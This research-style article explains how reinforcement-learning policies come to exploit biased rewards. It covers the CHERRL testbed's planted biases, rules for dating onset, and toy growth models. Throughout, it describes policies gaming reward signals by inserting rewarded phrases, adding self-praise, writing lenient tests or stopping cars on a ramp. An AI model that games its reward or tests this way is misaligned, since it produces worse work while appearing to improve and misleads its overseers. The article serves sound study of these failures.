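# How bias strength and feature cost determine how fast a policy exploits a biased reward

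## Training on a reward with a known error

Developers use reinforcement learning to train a language model further after it has learned to predict text. They give the model prompts, score each response with a number called the reward, and adjust the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. It is a probability distribution over the possible responses to each prompt, and training moves probability from some responses to others.

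The true reward is an ideal score that measures how good a response really is. Training instead uses a proxy reward, which usually contains errors. For example, it may score long answers or a confident tone too highly. If a policy produces more and more of whatever the proxy overrates, its proxy reward will rise while its true reward stalls or falls. Researchers call this reward hacking.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of the problem. It calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Its example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each, but the proxy pays only for the attic. A robot that cleans only the attic earns 1 from the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner, while a robot that cleans the other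 two rooms earns 0 and is worth 2, so the two reward functions rank these robots in opposite orders. A proxy that pays for both the attic and the bedroom is not hackable in this example, where each robot either cleans a room or doesn't. But if policies can choose at random, as language models do, Skalse and colleagues prove that any two reward functions are hackable unless one of them is constant or both rank all policies in the same order. Almost any proxy can therefore be hacked in principle, but the proof doesn't show whether a given training run will lead to hacking, or how soon.

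In deployed training, developers generally can't watch for hacking by logging the true reward next to the proxy. If they could easily compute the true reward, they would train on it. A program can check a sum against its known answer, but no program can compute the quality of medical advice or a short story. For such tasks, developers use a judge, a second language model that scores each response, often against a rubric (a written list of criteria). When the judge's scores rise, the policy may have improved or may have found something the judge scores too highly, and developers can't tell which from the scores alone.

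Researchers get around this in different ways. *Countdown-Code* is a small arithmetic environment in which the policy can either solve the problem or tamper with the test program, so an answer can pass the test without being correct. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses a panel of three frontier models from different families as a substitute for the true reward, though the judges can still miss the same errors. A third approach is to deliberately add an error to the reward, so that at least one error has a known size and researchers can measure its effect on training.

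### One step of GRPO

The training algorithm affects how an error in the reward reaches the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each response with others to the same prompt.

Suppose the prompt is a parent's question about whether a child's mild cold calls for antibiotics. The policy generates eight answers, and the judge scores them 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.12. GRPO then converts each reward into a group-normalized advantage:

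advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The fourth answer, at 0.7, gets an advantage of +1.63. The fifth, at 0.3, gets −1.63, and the two answers at 0.5 get zero. The update raises the probability of tokens (words or pieces of words) in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for those in answers with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A clipping rule limits the step. The algorithm divides a token's new probability by its probability when the policy wrote the answer, and once this ratio has moved far enough in the favoured direction, moving it further does not improve the objective. The policy then generates new groups of answers for the next prompts.

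Only reward differences within a group affect the gradient. If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no gradient. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers, describes this as common even when the checker is correct. A bonus for some phrase therefore has an effect only when some of the eight answers contain the phrase and others don't. If none contain it, no reward changes, and if all eight do, the bonus raises the group's mean by as much as each reward and cancels out.

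The usual form of GRPO also holds the policy near its starting point, by means of a quantity called KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence). To compute it, take a response from the trained policy, divide its probability under the trained policy by its probability under the starting policy, take the natural logarithm, and average over many responses. The result is in nats. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the trained policy favours responses that the starting policy rarely gave. For example, if a phrase appeared in 2% of responses at the start and in 90% after training, and nothing else about the policy changed, the KL divergence would be

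0.9 × ln(0.9/0.02) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.98) ≈ 3.2 nats

The KL penalty is this divergence multiplied by a coefficient β and subtracted from what training maximizes. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) gives the full objective. The reference point is typically the base model or its fine-tuned version from just before reinforcement learning, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025). With the penalty in place, a new behavior improves the objective only if it adds more reward than penalty. Some recipes, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), omit the penalty. Clipping then still slows each step, but no term in the objective pulls the policy back toward the reference.

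### A testbed with a planted bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built the testbed that supplies much of the evidence on how fast a policy exploits a biased reward. They call it CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL). They start from the assumption that any judge's score is a sum of the true reward, a bias term and some noise. Hacking, on their definition, means that the bias term grows during training while the true reward stays flat or falls. In an ordinary run nobody can see the terms separately, so they construct a reward from two parts that they can see:

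proxy reward = clean score + α × bonus

One judge applies the rubric to give each response a clean score. A second judge looks only for one chosen feature, such as a stock phrase, and returns 1 if the response has it and 0 if it doesn't. Training uses a proxy reward equal to the clean score plus α times the second judge's output, where α is 0.5 by default. The researchers log both parts, so they can divide the average gap between proxy reward and clean score by α to get the exact share of responses in which the second judge found the feature.

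In the example of the parent's question, we can suppose that the planted bias adds 0.5 to the reward for the phrase "feel free", as in "feel free to ask". The fifth answer is the worst of the eight. It correctly says that a cold needs no antibiotics, but leaves out the signs that should send the parent to a doctor. The clean judge gives it 0.3, but it ends with the rewarded phrase, so its proxy reward is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. The scores are invented, and the advantages are calculated from them using the formula.

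| Answer | Clean score | Advantage on clean scores | Has the phrase | Proxy reward | Advantage on proxy rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.82 | no | 0.4 | −1.23 |
| 2 | 0.6 | +0.82 | no | 0.6 | +0.28 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | no | 0.5 | −0.47 |
| 4 | 0.7 | +1.63 | no | 0.7 | +1.04 |
| 5 | 0.3 | −1.63 | yes | 0.8 | +1.80 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0 | no | 0.5 | −0.47 |
| 7 | 0.6 | +0.82 | no | 0.6 | +0.28 |
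| 8 | 0.4 | −0.82 | no | 0.4 | −1.23 |

With proxy rewards, the update pushes hardest towards the fifth answer, the one it would push hardest against with clean scores. The third and sixth answers, which were neutral under clean scores, now lose probability although they haven't changed. The update also reinforces everything in the fifth answer, including its thin medical content as well as the phrase. Over many groups, the reinforcement of the phrase accumulates because the phrase is the same each time, while the content differs from prompt to prompt.

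Wang and colleagues planted four kinds of bias. The lexical bias rewards particular words ("empower" in one dataset, "feel free" in the other), the format bias rewards a rigid layout such as a three-part structure, the tone bias rewards blessing phrases, and the self-praise bias rewards remarks that praise the response itself. They planted each bias separately in two datasets, which makes eight runs. VerInstruct contains instructions with checkable constraints, and HealthBench contains medical conversations that domain experts wrote, with rubrics for scoring the replies. Every run used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with four billion parameters, as the policy, and the larger Qwen3.5-27B served as both judges. The paper doesn't report the group size or the value of β, both of which affect how quickly a rare feature can spread.

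Six of the eight runs ended in reward hacking, which also lowered scores on separate benchmarks. The policy started at 42.8 on HealthBench, and training on HealthBench raised this to 47.4 without a planted bias but lowered it to 36.1 with the self-praise bias. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the policy started at 31.7, and training on VerInstruct raised this to 33.3 without a bias but lowered it to 23.7 with self-praise.

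All of this relies on the clean score as a stand-in for the true reward. To test it, two of the paper's authors hand-scored responses from 24 randomly chosen evaluation steps, using the same rubrics as the clean judge. Their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about a fifth of the default bonus, small enough that the clean score can show a large divergence. The test is weaker evidence that the clean judge has no bias of its own. The judge is a language model, and "clean" means only that nobody has added a bonus to its score. If it already favored friendly closings, an average error of 0.095 would not reveal that, and the clean score would overrate the policy just when the planted phrase was spreading.

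### Why a bias is different from noise

A reward can also be wrong at random, which is much less harmful. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as random noise if, given the true reward, it is independent of both the prompt and the response, and as systematic if it depends on them, for instance on whether the response contains a certain keyword.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how random noise in the reward affects training. They trained Qwen3 8B to solve short Python problems, with unit tests as the reward. With probability *p*, they inverted every test result for a whole group of responses, making a new random draw each time a prompt came up. Without noise, the policy scored 0.890 on held-out problems late in training. Its score stayed within one percentage point of that with up to 20%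 of groups inverted, fell by about two points at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. The interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the loss there could be larger than one point.

The algebra behind this tolerance is short. Inverting a group turns each reward *r* into 1 − *r*, which reverses the sign of every advantage and leaves its size alone. On average, then, the policy receives

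(1 − *p*) × advantage + *p* × (−advantage) = (1 − 2*p*) × advantage

At *p* = 0.2, the best answer in the antibiotics group would have an expected advantage of 0.98 instead of 1.63, and the worst would have −0.98. The answers keep their order, and learning only slows. At *p* = 0.5, the signal vanishes. Because of clipping, the real update doesn't follow these figures exactly, and the effect also depends on the pattern of the noise. When Plesner and colleagues inverted 10% of individual responses instead of whole groups, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864, though they had only two such runs.

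The first step of the argument fails for a planted bonus, because its errors favour the same feature in every group and so don't average out. In the table above, they changed the order of the answers instead of shrinking the gaps. The policy can also make the error more frequent. A checker's false-positive rate, the share of worthless responses that it accepts, stays the same under random noise as the policy changes, but it can rise under a systematic error. In one of Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, the checker accepted answers that were close to correct but wrong, and its false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50.

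Gupta and Joshi also tried a checker that accepted any response containing a chosen keyword. When the keyword was "Certainly", the policy learned to open with that word, and its accuracy levelled off early and ended at 64.3%. When it was "python", the policy began writing Python-like code with made-up output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. With a correct checker, final accuracy was 85.6%. Moderate random noise on the same task only delayed learning.

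For this reason, the fact that training tolerated 20 or 30% noise in the Python experiments is weak evidence about training with a biased judge. Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled noise does not model persistent blind spots. They also ran one training with each of two language models as the judge. With the weaker judge, the reward kept rising while the score on executed tests fell from 0.704 to 0.652. That looks like reward hacking, but they do not call it proof of any particular exploit.

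Not every systematic error leads to hacking. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes a case in which leaky unit tests always passed certain wrong programs. The leak inflated the training reward, but accuracy on held-out problems did not change and false positives did not grow over 800 steps. Hacking depends on whether the policy can learn to trigger the error. CHERRL's biases all reward something the policy can write into a response, so they are exploitable from the start, but the time exploitation took still varied by hundreds of steps.

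Three properties of a planted bias could explain such differences. Bias strength is the extra reward the feature earns. In CHERRL this is α, which Wang and colleagues vary from 0.3 to 1.0. Feature cost is how hard it is for the policy to produce more of the feature. They measure it by explicitly asking Qwen3-4B for the feature and counting how often it succeeds. Correlation with true quality is the feature's tendency to appear in responses that are good anyway, which they measure early in training with an odds ratio.

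## Onset, growth and why exploitation looks sudden

In the six CHERRL runs that ended in reward hacking, exploitation began between steps 68 and 478. "Fast" can mean three things here. Onset is the training step at which exploitation passes a stated threshold. Post-onset growth is how quickly the biased feature spreads after onset. The final level is the share of responses that show the feature when training ends.

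Wang and colleagues use "discoverability" for how soon the policy finds a bias and "exploitability" for how quickly the policy amplifies it afterwards. A policy can find a bias late and still amplify it quickly. With the self-praise bias on HealthBench, hacking began at step 460, but the run then took only six steps to go from the loosest to the strictest threshold they used. With the format bias on VerInstruct, hacking began earlier, at step 301, but took 142 steps to go between the same thresholds. In every hacking run except the format one, the frequency of the feature rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after onset.

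The final level of hacking depends on when training stops. If Wang and colleagues had stopped at step 400, both self-praise runs would have counted as free of hacking.

### Three rules for dating onset

The CHERRL rule identifies onset from two signals, the reward gap and prevalence. The reward gap is the difference between proxy reward and clean score, averaged over all responses at a step. A gap of 0.1 means that 20% of the responses earned the bonus. Prevalence is the share of high-scoring responses (those with a proxy reward of at least 0.99) in which fixed text-matching rules detect the feature. Wang and colleagues average each signal over five steps centred on the current step, and onset is the first step at which both averages reach their thresholds.

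The onset estimate combines three thresholds for the reward gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four for prevalence (15, 20, 25 and 30%), which gives 12 candidate dates. The most frequent candidate becomes the onset, and the earliest and latest form an interval around it. For the format run, the onset is 301 and the interval is [301, 443].

Prevalence among the high-scoring responses that the rule examines is usually higher than the feature's share of all responses, because a response with the feature needs a clean score of only 0.49 to count as high-scoring, while one without it needs 0.99. The reward gap acts as a check on this over-representation.

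To test whether people could see the features reliably, five of the paper's authors rated the feature as absent, emerging or dominant in each of 120 responses from four runs, without knowing the stage of training. All five agreed on 85 responses, and only one of the other 35 received both "absent" and "dominant" ratings. This supports the claim that the features are recognizable, but it can't show that 301 is a better date than 350.

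In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained two small Qwen3 models on LeetCode programming problems with a loophole. In one version, the prompt mentions but doesn't show the function that will test the solution, so the policy can write its own lenient test and earn the same reward as for a correct program. They define onset more simply, as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses hack. If a run never reaches half, they set its onset to the last step, which makes it look the same as a run that first reaches half at that step.

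Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used a much lower threshold for onset. They trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems, using judges that sometimes accept worthless answers such as a lone opening brace. Every 10 steps, they had the policy answer 100 evaluation problems twice. For each known type of worthless answer, they computed the share of the 200 outputs that were of that type, were wrong and still passed the judge. They dated onset to the first of two consecutive evaluations in which this share was at least five percentage points above its value at step 0. Subtracting the starting value keeps errors that the judge accepted all along from counting as learned exploitation.

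The two rules also differ in what they count as hacking. Deng and colleagues include failed attempts to hack, as well as correct programs that come with a rigged test. Lyu and colleagues count only wrong answers that earned the reward. A policy that often tried an exploit without success could therefore pass the halfway mark under the first rule and have no onset under the second.

In the format run, prevalence alone can give a much earlier onset date than the joint rule. Wang and colleagues found that prevalence passed 20% at step 171 and 30% at step 311. The joint rule gives no date before step 301, even with its lowest thresholds, so the reward gap must have reached its threshold later than prevalence did. At step 171, fewer than about 16% of all responses were earning the bonus.

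| Rule | Threshold | Date for the VerInstruct format run |
|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | 5 points above the start, twice in a row | by about step 171, if prevalence began at 15% or less |
| Wang and colleagues | reward gap and prevalence together | 301, with an interval from 301 to 443 |
| Deng and colleagues | half of all responses | after step 443, if at all |

The top and bottom dates are estimates. Lyu and colleagues' rule works only for answers that are plainly right or wrong, which rubric scores don't provide, so the table uses only the rule's five-point rise. The bottom date is based on the strictest pair of thresholds in CHERRL, which requires a reward gap of 0.12 (24% of responses earning the bonus). The run didn't reach that gap until step 443.

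The choice of onset rule matters much less when prevalence rises steeply. With the lexical bias on HealthBench, the joint rule puts onset at step 91 [91, 95], and prevalence passed 20% at step 93, 40% at step 103 and 60% at step 111. Thresholds between 20% and 60% would therefore give onset dates at most 18 steps apart. This means onset dates from different papers are comparable only for features that spread quickly.

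Chance also affects when exploitation begins. Deng and colleagues trained ten times with each of eight recipes, changing only the random seed, and repeatedly split each set of ten runs into two halves. The median onsets of the two halves differed by 24% on average. CHERRL's published onsets come from single runs, so chance could easily explain the difference between steps 91 and 116, but it is unlikely to explain the difference between steps 68 and 478.

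### A model with two options

A small model helps to explain why onset can look sudden, though it leaves out most of what happens in real training. Suppose the policy has only two options, a response with the biased feature and one without it. The feature's share of responses is *p*, and responses with the feature earn δ more reward on average. The learning rate is η.

It is easier to follow the log-odds of the feature than its share:

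z = ln(p / (1 − p))

The log-odds are zero when half of responses have the feature, about −4.6 when 1% do, and about −6.9 when 0.1% do.

One possible growth law is proportional selection, in which every step multiplies the odds of the feature by the same factor. The log-odds then rise at a constant rate:

dz/dt = ηδ

For example, if ηδ is 0.1 per step, the odds grow by about 10% per step, and the feature takes 46 steps to go from 1% to 50%.

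The plain policy gradient behaves differently because the policy learns only from responses that it actually generates. Geodesic, an alignment research group, derives the update in a toy model published on the forum LessWrong. The push on each option is its probability multiplied by its advantage, which this model doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Here the average reward already includes the bonus for a share *p* of responses, so the feature's advantage is δ(1 − p). Multiplying by its probability gives

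dz/dt = ηδp(1 − p)

(If each option has its own adjustable parameter, a factor of 2 appears, which η can absorb.) At a share of 1%, p(1 − p) is about 0.01, so the log-odds rise a hundred times more slowly than under proportional selection. At 50% they rise only four times more slowly, so the feature's growth speeds up as it becomes common.

Solving the equation gives the time between any two shares:

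time = [2z + e^z − e^(−z)] / (ηδ), taken at the end minus the same expression at the start

For a rare feature, the last term is by far the largest and is roughly 1/p. Halving the starting share therefore almost doubles the wait. The table gives times in units of 1/(ηδ).

| Change in the feature's share | Proportional selection | Plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 50% | 6.9 | 1,013 |
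| 1% to 50% | 4.6 | 108 |
| 1% to 10% | 2.4 | 95 |
| 10% to 90% | 4.4 | 27 |

Suppose that ηδ is 1 per step and that the feature starts at 1%. Under the plain gradient, its share rises to 10% in the first 95 steps, then to 90% in the next 27. The policy produces the feature from the start, and the same equation describes its growth before and after 10%. But on a graph the growth looks like a long flat stretch followed by a jump, so someone watching the run might mistakenly conclude that the policy had just discovered the bias.

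The HealthBench self-praise run allows a rough comparison of the two laws. It passed CHERRL's loosest thresholds at step 460 and its strictest at step 466. Between those steps, either the share of responses earning the bonus rose from 16% to at least 24%, or prevalence rose from 15% to at least 30%. Even in the slower case, the log-odds rose by 0.5 in six steps. If they had risen at that rate since step 0, the feature's starting share would have been below one in 10^17, and the policy would in practice never have produced it. Under the plain gradient, the same calculation gives a believable starting share of a few tenths of a percent.

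The plain gradient therefore predicts a late, steep onset for a rare feature, which proportional selection at a constant rate can't produce. Lyu and colleagues' runs also favor the plain gradient, since the time to onset was roughly inversely proportional to how often a flaw earned reward at the start. Neither result proves that the plain gradient is correct. The reward gap might have widened during the self-praise run, for instance if the policy at first added self-praise mainly to poor answers. Real training also uses optimizers such as AdamW, which rescale each parameter's gradient by its recent size, so small gradients can have more effect than they do in this model.

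### Rare features and chance

The product p(1 − p)δ is also the covariance between having the feature and earning reward. Evolutionary biologists use the same quantity in the Price equation, which relates the spread of a trait to its covariance with reproductive success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies this equation to reinforcement learning. In its simplest experiment, GRPO trains a policy that is a table of probabilities. Reward depends only on an action's quality, but some actions also carry a trait correlated with quality. The trait spreads when the correlation is positive and declines when it is negative, and the Price equation tracks both closely. If no action carries the trait, its frequency can't change.

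This matters for the two CHERRL runs in which no hacking appeared, one with the tone bias on VerInstruct and the other with the format bias on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features were too rare in their domains for the policy to find them in time. A bonus can't spread a feature that is absent, but it slowly spreads one that is rare. Under the plain gradient, a feature that starts at 0.1% takes about nine times as long to reach half of responses as one that starts at 1%. Absent and rare features look alike in a run of a few hundred steps, so the lack of hacking in such a run is weak evidence that a longer run would also show none.

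The model's smooth curve is also an average over many possible runs. Lyu and colleagues generate 256 responses per step, eight for each of 32 prompts. With a starting share of 0.1%, about 77% of early steps contain no response with the feature. Early growth therefore depends on when the feature appears and on whether the other seven responses to the same prompt are good or bad.

Geodesic simulated this effect with three options, two of which earned the same high reward and were equally likely at the start of every run. With unlimited samples they would have stayed equal, but with finite samples one often took over because the policy happened to generate it more often in the first few steps. Outcomes varied less with larger batches and a lower learning rate. Early luck like this could plausibly explain the spread in onset among Deng and colleagues' repeated runs. It would also fit their finding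 that generating more responses per prompt can make onset earlier, since a larger sample tends to include a rare hack sooner.

### When real improvement comes first

In the two-option model, the policy cannot get better at its task. Geodesic's second simulation makes this possible by letting the policy fail, make an honest attempt or hack. Honest attempts succeed on 80% of tasks, while hacking always earns the reward without completing the task. If honest attempts and hacks are equally common at the start, the policy shifts to hacking. If hacks are much rarer at the start, it first learns to make honest attempts and only later shifts to hacking.

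The delay comes from the same two factors, probability and advantage. While most responses fail, the average reward is low, so honest attempts and hacks both have a large advantage, and the more common honest attempts grow faster. Once honest attempts dominate, the average reward is close to 0.8, so they are barely better than average, while a hack is still 0.2 better. The two-option model then applies with δ = 0.2, and hacks take five times as long to grow as they would with a reward gap of 1. If hacks make up 1% of responses at that point, their share again stays almost flat for most of the remaining time.

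As hacking takes over, the proxy reward rises from 0.8 to 1, which looks like ordinary late progress, while the true reward falls from 0.8 to 0. In this model, a long period of honest improvement does not prevent later hacking. The continuous version always ends with the option that earns the highest reward, however rare it was at first, as long as its probability was above zero. A KL penalty, which the model omits, could stop the shift before it is complete.

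Lyu and colleagues also saw one exploit replace another. In four runs, they trained the starting policy to produce two kinds of worthless answer. One was more common, but the judge accepted the other more often. The common one was exploited first in all four runs. In three of them, the better-accepted exploit reached onset 10, 20 and 130 steps later and had replaced the common one by step 300. Their explanation is that a type of answer gains ground only while the judge accepts it more often than the average response in its group. Once the common exploit fills most of a group, its acceptance rate is close to that average, so only an exploit with a higher rate can still grow. In the fourth run, the better-accepted exploit had already disappeared from the policy's outputs, so it couldn't take over.

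The exploit with the earliest onset may therefore not dominate at the end. In those three runs, a log of only the first exploit would show its share falling, which a reader could mistake for recovery.

### Sudden changes with capability

The best-known evidence for sudden reward hacking comes from comparing separately trained policies of different sizes, not from following one policy through training. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained small networks to control traffic, set pandemic restrictions, dose insulin and play an Atari game, using nine faulty proxy rewards in all. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the policies grew. The fall was abrupt in four of those five, and Pan et al. called this a phase transition, a threshold in capability at which behavior changes in kind.

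In one traffic simulation, the policy controls cars trying to merge onto a highway. The true reward favors short commutes, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Smaller policies merge their cars, which slows the other traffic slightly. Larger policies stop their cars on the ramp. The many cars already on the highway then keep their speed, so the average rises while the passengers on the ramp remain stuck.

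Pan and colleagues found the four phase transitions by comparing models of different sizes. A graph of reward against model size can show a sudden drop even if each policy changed gradually during its own training. The researchers also varied training time in one check, on the Atari game, where the proxy and true rewards rose together at first, and then the true reward fell as training continued.

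The two-option model can produce such a cliff without any threshold. Suppose three policies start with the feature in 1% of responses and train under the plain gradient for the same time, with ηδ at 80%, 100% and 120% of a reference value. After 100 time units, as defined for the policy at the reference value, the feature appears in 4%, 16% and 89% of their responses. If larger models learn faster or get more reward from an exploit, a modest difference in size could separate a policy that seems safe from one that hacks almost all the time, even though the smaller one would have reached the same point with more training.

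This doesn't show that Pan and colleagues' transitions were of that kind. A small network may be unable to represent the better exploit, or to carry it out well enough to increase its reward. In that case the threshold is real, and no amount of extra training would get the small policy past it. Training the smaller policy for much longer would test this. If it eventually stops its cars on the ramp too, the sudden transition came from a difference in learning speed.

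When a single run changes suddenly, the feature's log-odds before the jump can distinguish smooth growth from a real threshold. Under smooth growth, the log-odds should already be rising, slowly at first and then faster, in a way that the feature's share and reward gap can account for. A real threshold would appear as a change in the growth rate that neither can explain. However, a rare feature is hard to measure. At a share of 0.1%, a sample of 200 responses will usually contain no examples, and even 4,000 will contain only about four, so a flat line at zero in an ordinary training log is compatible with both explanations.

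Real thresholds can also arise when two behaviors compete. The forum post *Physics of RL* models whether a policy comes to reason about how to get reward or instead learns habits that earn reward without such reasoning. If the habits improve quickly enough during training, they close the reward gap before the reasoning becomes common, and the reasoning never takes over, however long training lasts. With slightly different starting conditions, it does take over. In the model, more varied training environments can make up for a lower starting probability of the reasoning, and the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot of these two quantities. In the two-option model, by contrast, δ stays constant, so the biased feature always takes over eventually, and its starting share affects only when this happens.

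Both forum models assume their growth laws, and Geodesic says that its simulations don't prove that language models behave this way. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, is more empirical. It introduces trait selection decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several reinforcement learning pipelines and models. Applying such measurements to a planted bias could help separate the two explanations of a sudden onset. Smooth growth is enough to explain the jump if the feature's advantage stays steady while its share climbs, whereas a sharp rise in the advantage just before onset would mean that something in the training had changed.

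## Bias strength

In the two-option model, the wait before a biased feature takes over is inversely proportional to its reward bonus, so doubling the bonus should halve the wait. The effect was weaker in the CHERRL experiments, where raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 shortened the time to onset by about half in one setting and by about a sixth in another.

Bias strength can be measured in three useful units. The raw bonus α is in the same units as the reward. Clean scores in CHERRL run from 0 to 1, so the default α of 0.5 is half that range. Raw α limits how much true reward the policy can lose because of the bias.

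The second unit is α/*s*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the clean scores among responses to the same prompt. If *s* is 0.2, a bonus of 0.5 equals 2.5 standard deviations of the clean score. This ratio largely determines how strongly each GRPO update favours the feature, and so how fast the feature spreads.

The third unit is α/β, the bonus divided by the coefficient of the KL penalty. It determines how common the feature would be if training ran until nothing more could be gained.

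### Where training would end

With a KL penalty, the policy that training would eventually reach has a simple form. It gives each response a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(proxy reward / β)

The bonus adds α to the proxy reward of every response with the feature, which multiplies this quantity by e^(α/β). Responses without the feature get no such factor. The odds of the feature are therefore e^(α/β) times what they would be at the optimum without a bonus, and the log-odds are higher by exactly α/β. If responses with the feature are neither better nor worse than the rest, the optimum without a bonus leaves the feature at its starting share, which gives these final shares:

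| Starting share | α/β = 2 | α/β = 5 | α/β = 8 | α/β = 12.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 60% | 97% | 99.96% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 13% | 75% | 99.6% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0007% | 0.015% | 0.3% | 21% |

The last column uses CHERRL's default bonus of 0.5. CHERRL's β is unknown, so the column uses 0.04, the value *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) used for GRPO. At that value, even a bonus of 0.3 would take a feature from 1% to 95% of responses. The three bonuses in CHERRL would then lead to almost the same final share and differ only in how long they take to reach it.

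With a bonus of 0.5, β would have to be above 0.11 to keep a feature that starts in 1% of responses from reaching half of them. But the penalty would hold back responses that were truly better by 0.5 just as much.

GRPO shifts the policy further toward the bonus than the table suggests, because it divides rewards by the group's standard deviation but doesn't divide the penalty. If the standard deviation is 0.25, the bonus has four times as much weight relative to the penalty as α/β implies.

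### Three bonus sizes in CHERRL

Wang and colleagues repeated two of their hacking runs with α at 0.3 and 1.0 as well as 0.5. One used the lexical bias on HealthBench (the phrase "feel free"), and the other used the format bias on VerInstruct (the three-part layout). The table shows when each run reached onset and when prevalence first passed certain levels, measured in steps.

| | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 | α = 1.0 |
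|---|---|---|---|
| **Lexical bias, HealthBench** | | | |
| Onset, with interval | 133 [133, 141] | 91 [91, 95] | 70 [70, 81] |
| Prevalence of 20% | 139 | 93 | 80 |
| Prevalence of 40% | 151 | 103 | 91 |
| Prevalence of 60% | 168 | 111 | 100 |
| **Format bias, VerInstruct** | | | |
| Onset, with interval | 316 [316, 360+] | 301 [301, 443] | 262 [262, 360+] |
| Prevalence of 20% | 171 | 171 | 169 |
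| Prevalence of 25% | 227 | 224 | 218 |
| Prevalence of 30% | 311 | 311 | 312 |

A larger bonus brought an earlier onset in both settings. Between the smallest and largest bonus, the elasticity (the percentage change in time to onset for each 1% increase in α) is about −0.53 for the lexical bias and −0.16 for the format bias. The two-option model predicts −1. At the measured elasticities, doubling the bonus would shorten the time to onset by about 31% for the lexical bias and 10% for the format bias.

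For the lexical bias, most of the effect came from the first increase in strength. The elasticity was −0.74 between 0.3 and 0.5, and −0.38 between 0.5 and 1.0. The format bias showed the opposite pattern, with elasticities of −0.10 and then −0.20, but both effects are so small that chance could have reversed their order.

Growth after onset depended less on the bonus. The format feature took 140, 140 and 143 steps to go from 20% to 30% prevalence at the three values of α. Wang and colleagues call such speeds "virtually invariant" and attribute them to how hard the feature is for the policy to produce, which the next section covers. That description fits the lexical bias less well, since going from 20% to 60% took 29, 18 and 20 steps. Growth took about 60% longer with the weakest bonus than with the middle one. Nearly all of the extra time came between 40% and 60%, which took 17 steps with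 the weakest bonus and eight or nine with the others.

The onset dates may exaggerate the effect of bias strength. A reward gap of 0.10 means that 33% of responses earned the bonus at α = 0.3, but only 10% at α = 1.0. If the sweep used the same onset thresholds for every α, a run with a larger bonus could reach onset with far less hacking.

The size of the bonus skews prevalence in a similar way. With a bonus of 0.3, a response with the feature needs a clean score of 0.69 to count as high-scoring, but with a bonus of 1.0 it counts whatever its clean score.

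The lexical result mostly holds when measured by prevalence, which passed 20% at step 139 with the weakest bonus and step 80 with the strongest. This difference is almost as large as the difference in onset. For the format feature, prevalence reached each level at nearly the same step whatever the bonus, so the earlier onset at α = 1.0 may come partly or wholly from the fixed gap thresholds.

The three format runs reached 30% prevalence within one step of each other, which is surprising because onset varied considerably among Deng and colleagues' repeated runs. The three runs may have shared a random seed and an order of prompts, or something other than the bonus may have determined how fast the layout spread. A run with α = 0 would test the second explanation, but the sweep starts at 0.3. The bonus probably had some effect, since the policy trained with the format bias scored 27.3 on IFBench,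 compared with 33.3 for the policy trained without any bias.

The sweep covers only two settings, with one run at each bonus size. The 17% change in format onset and the lexical change from step 91 to step 70 are both well within the variation that Deng and colleagues saw from chance alone. Only the full lexical change, from step 133 to step 70, is clearly larger.

### Why a larger bonus has a diminishing effect

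Group normalization is one explanation, because a large bonus increases both a response's distance from the group mean and the standard deviation by which that distance is divided. The table shows the effect on the worst and best of the eight antibiotics answers.

| α | Advantage of the worst answer (has the phrase) | Advantage of the best answer (lacks it) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.63 | +1.63 |
| 0.3 | +0.63 | +1.64 |
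| 0.5 | +1.80 | +1.04 |
| 1.0 | +2.48 | +0.28 |
| 2.0 | +2.61 | −0.08 |

Doubling the bonus from 0.5 to 1.0 raises the worst answer's advantage by little more than a third, and doubling it again adds about 5%. Meanwhile, the best answer loses nearly all its advantage. Beyond a certain size, a stronger bias hardly speeds up the phrase's spread, but it continues to mask quality differences among the other answers.

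For a more general formula, let *p* be the share of a group's responses that have the feature, and suppose that these are of average quality. Their advantage is then

α(1 − *p*) / √(*s*² + α²*p*(1 − *p*))

When α is small compared with *s*, the second term under the root is negligible and the advantage grows in proportion to α. When α is large, it cancels out and the advantage approaches √((1 − *p*)/*p*). If one response in a group of eight earns the bonus, its advantage can't exceed √7, or about 2.65.

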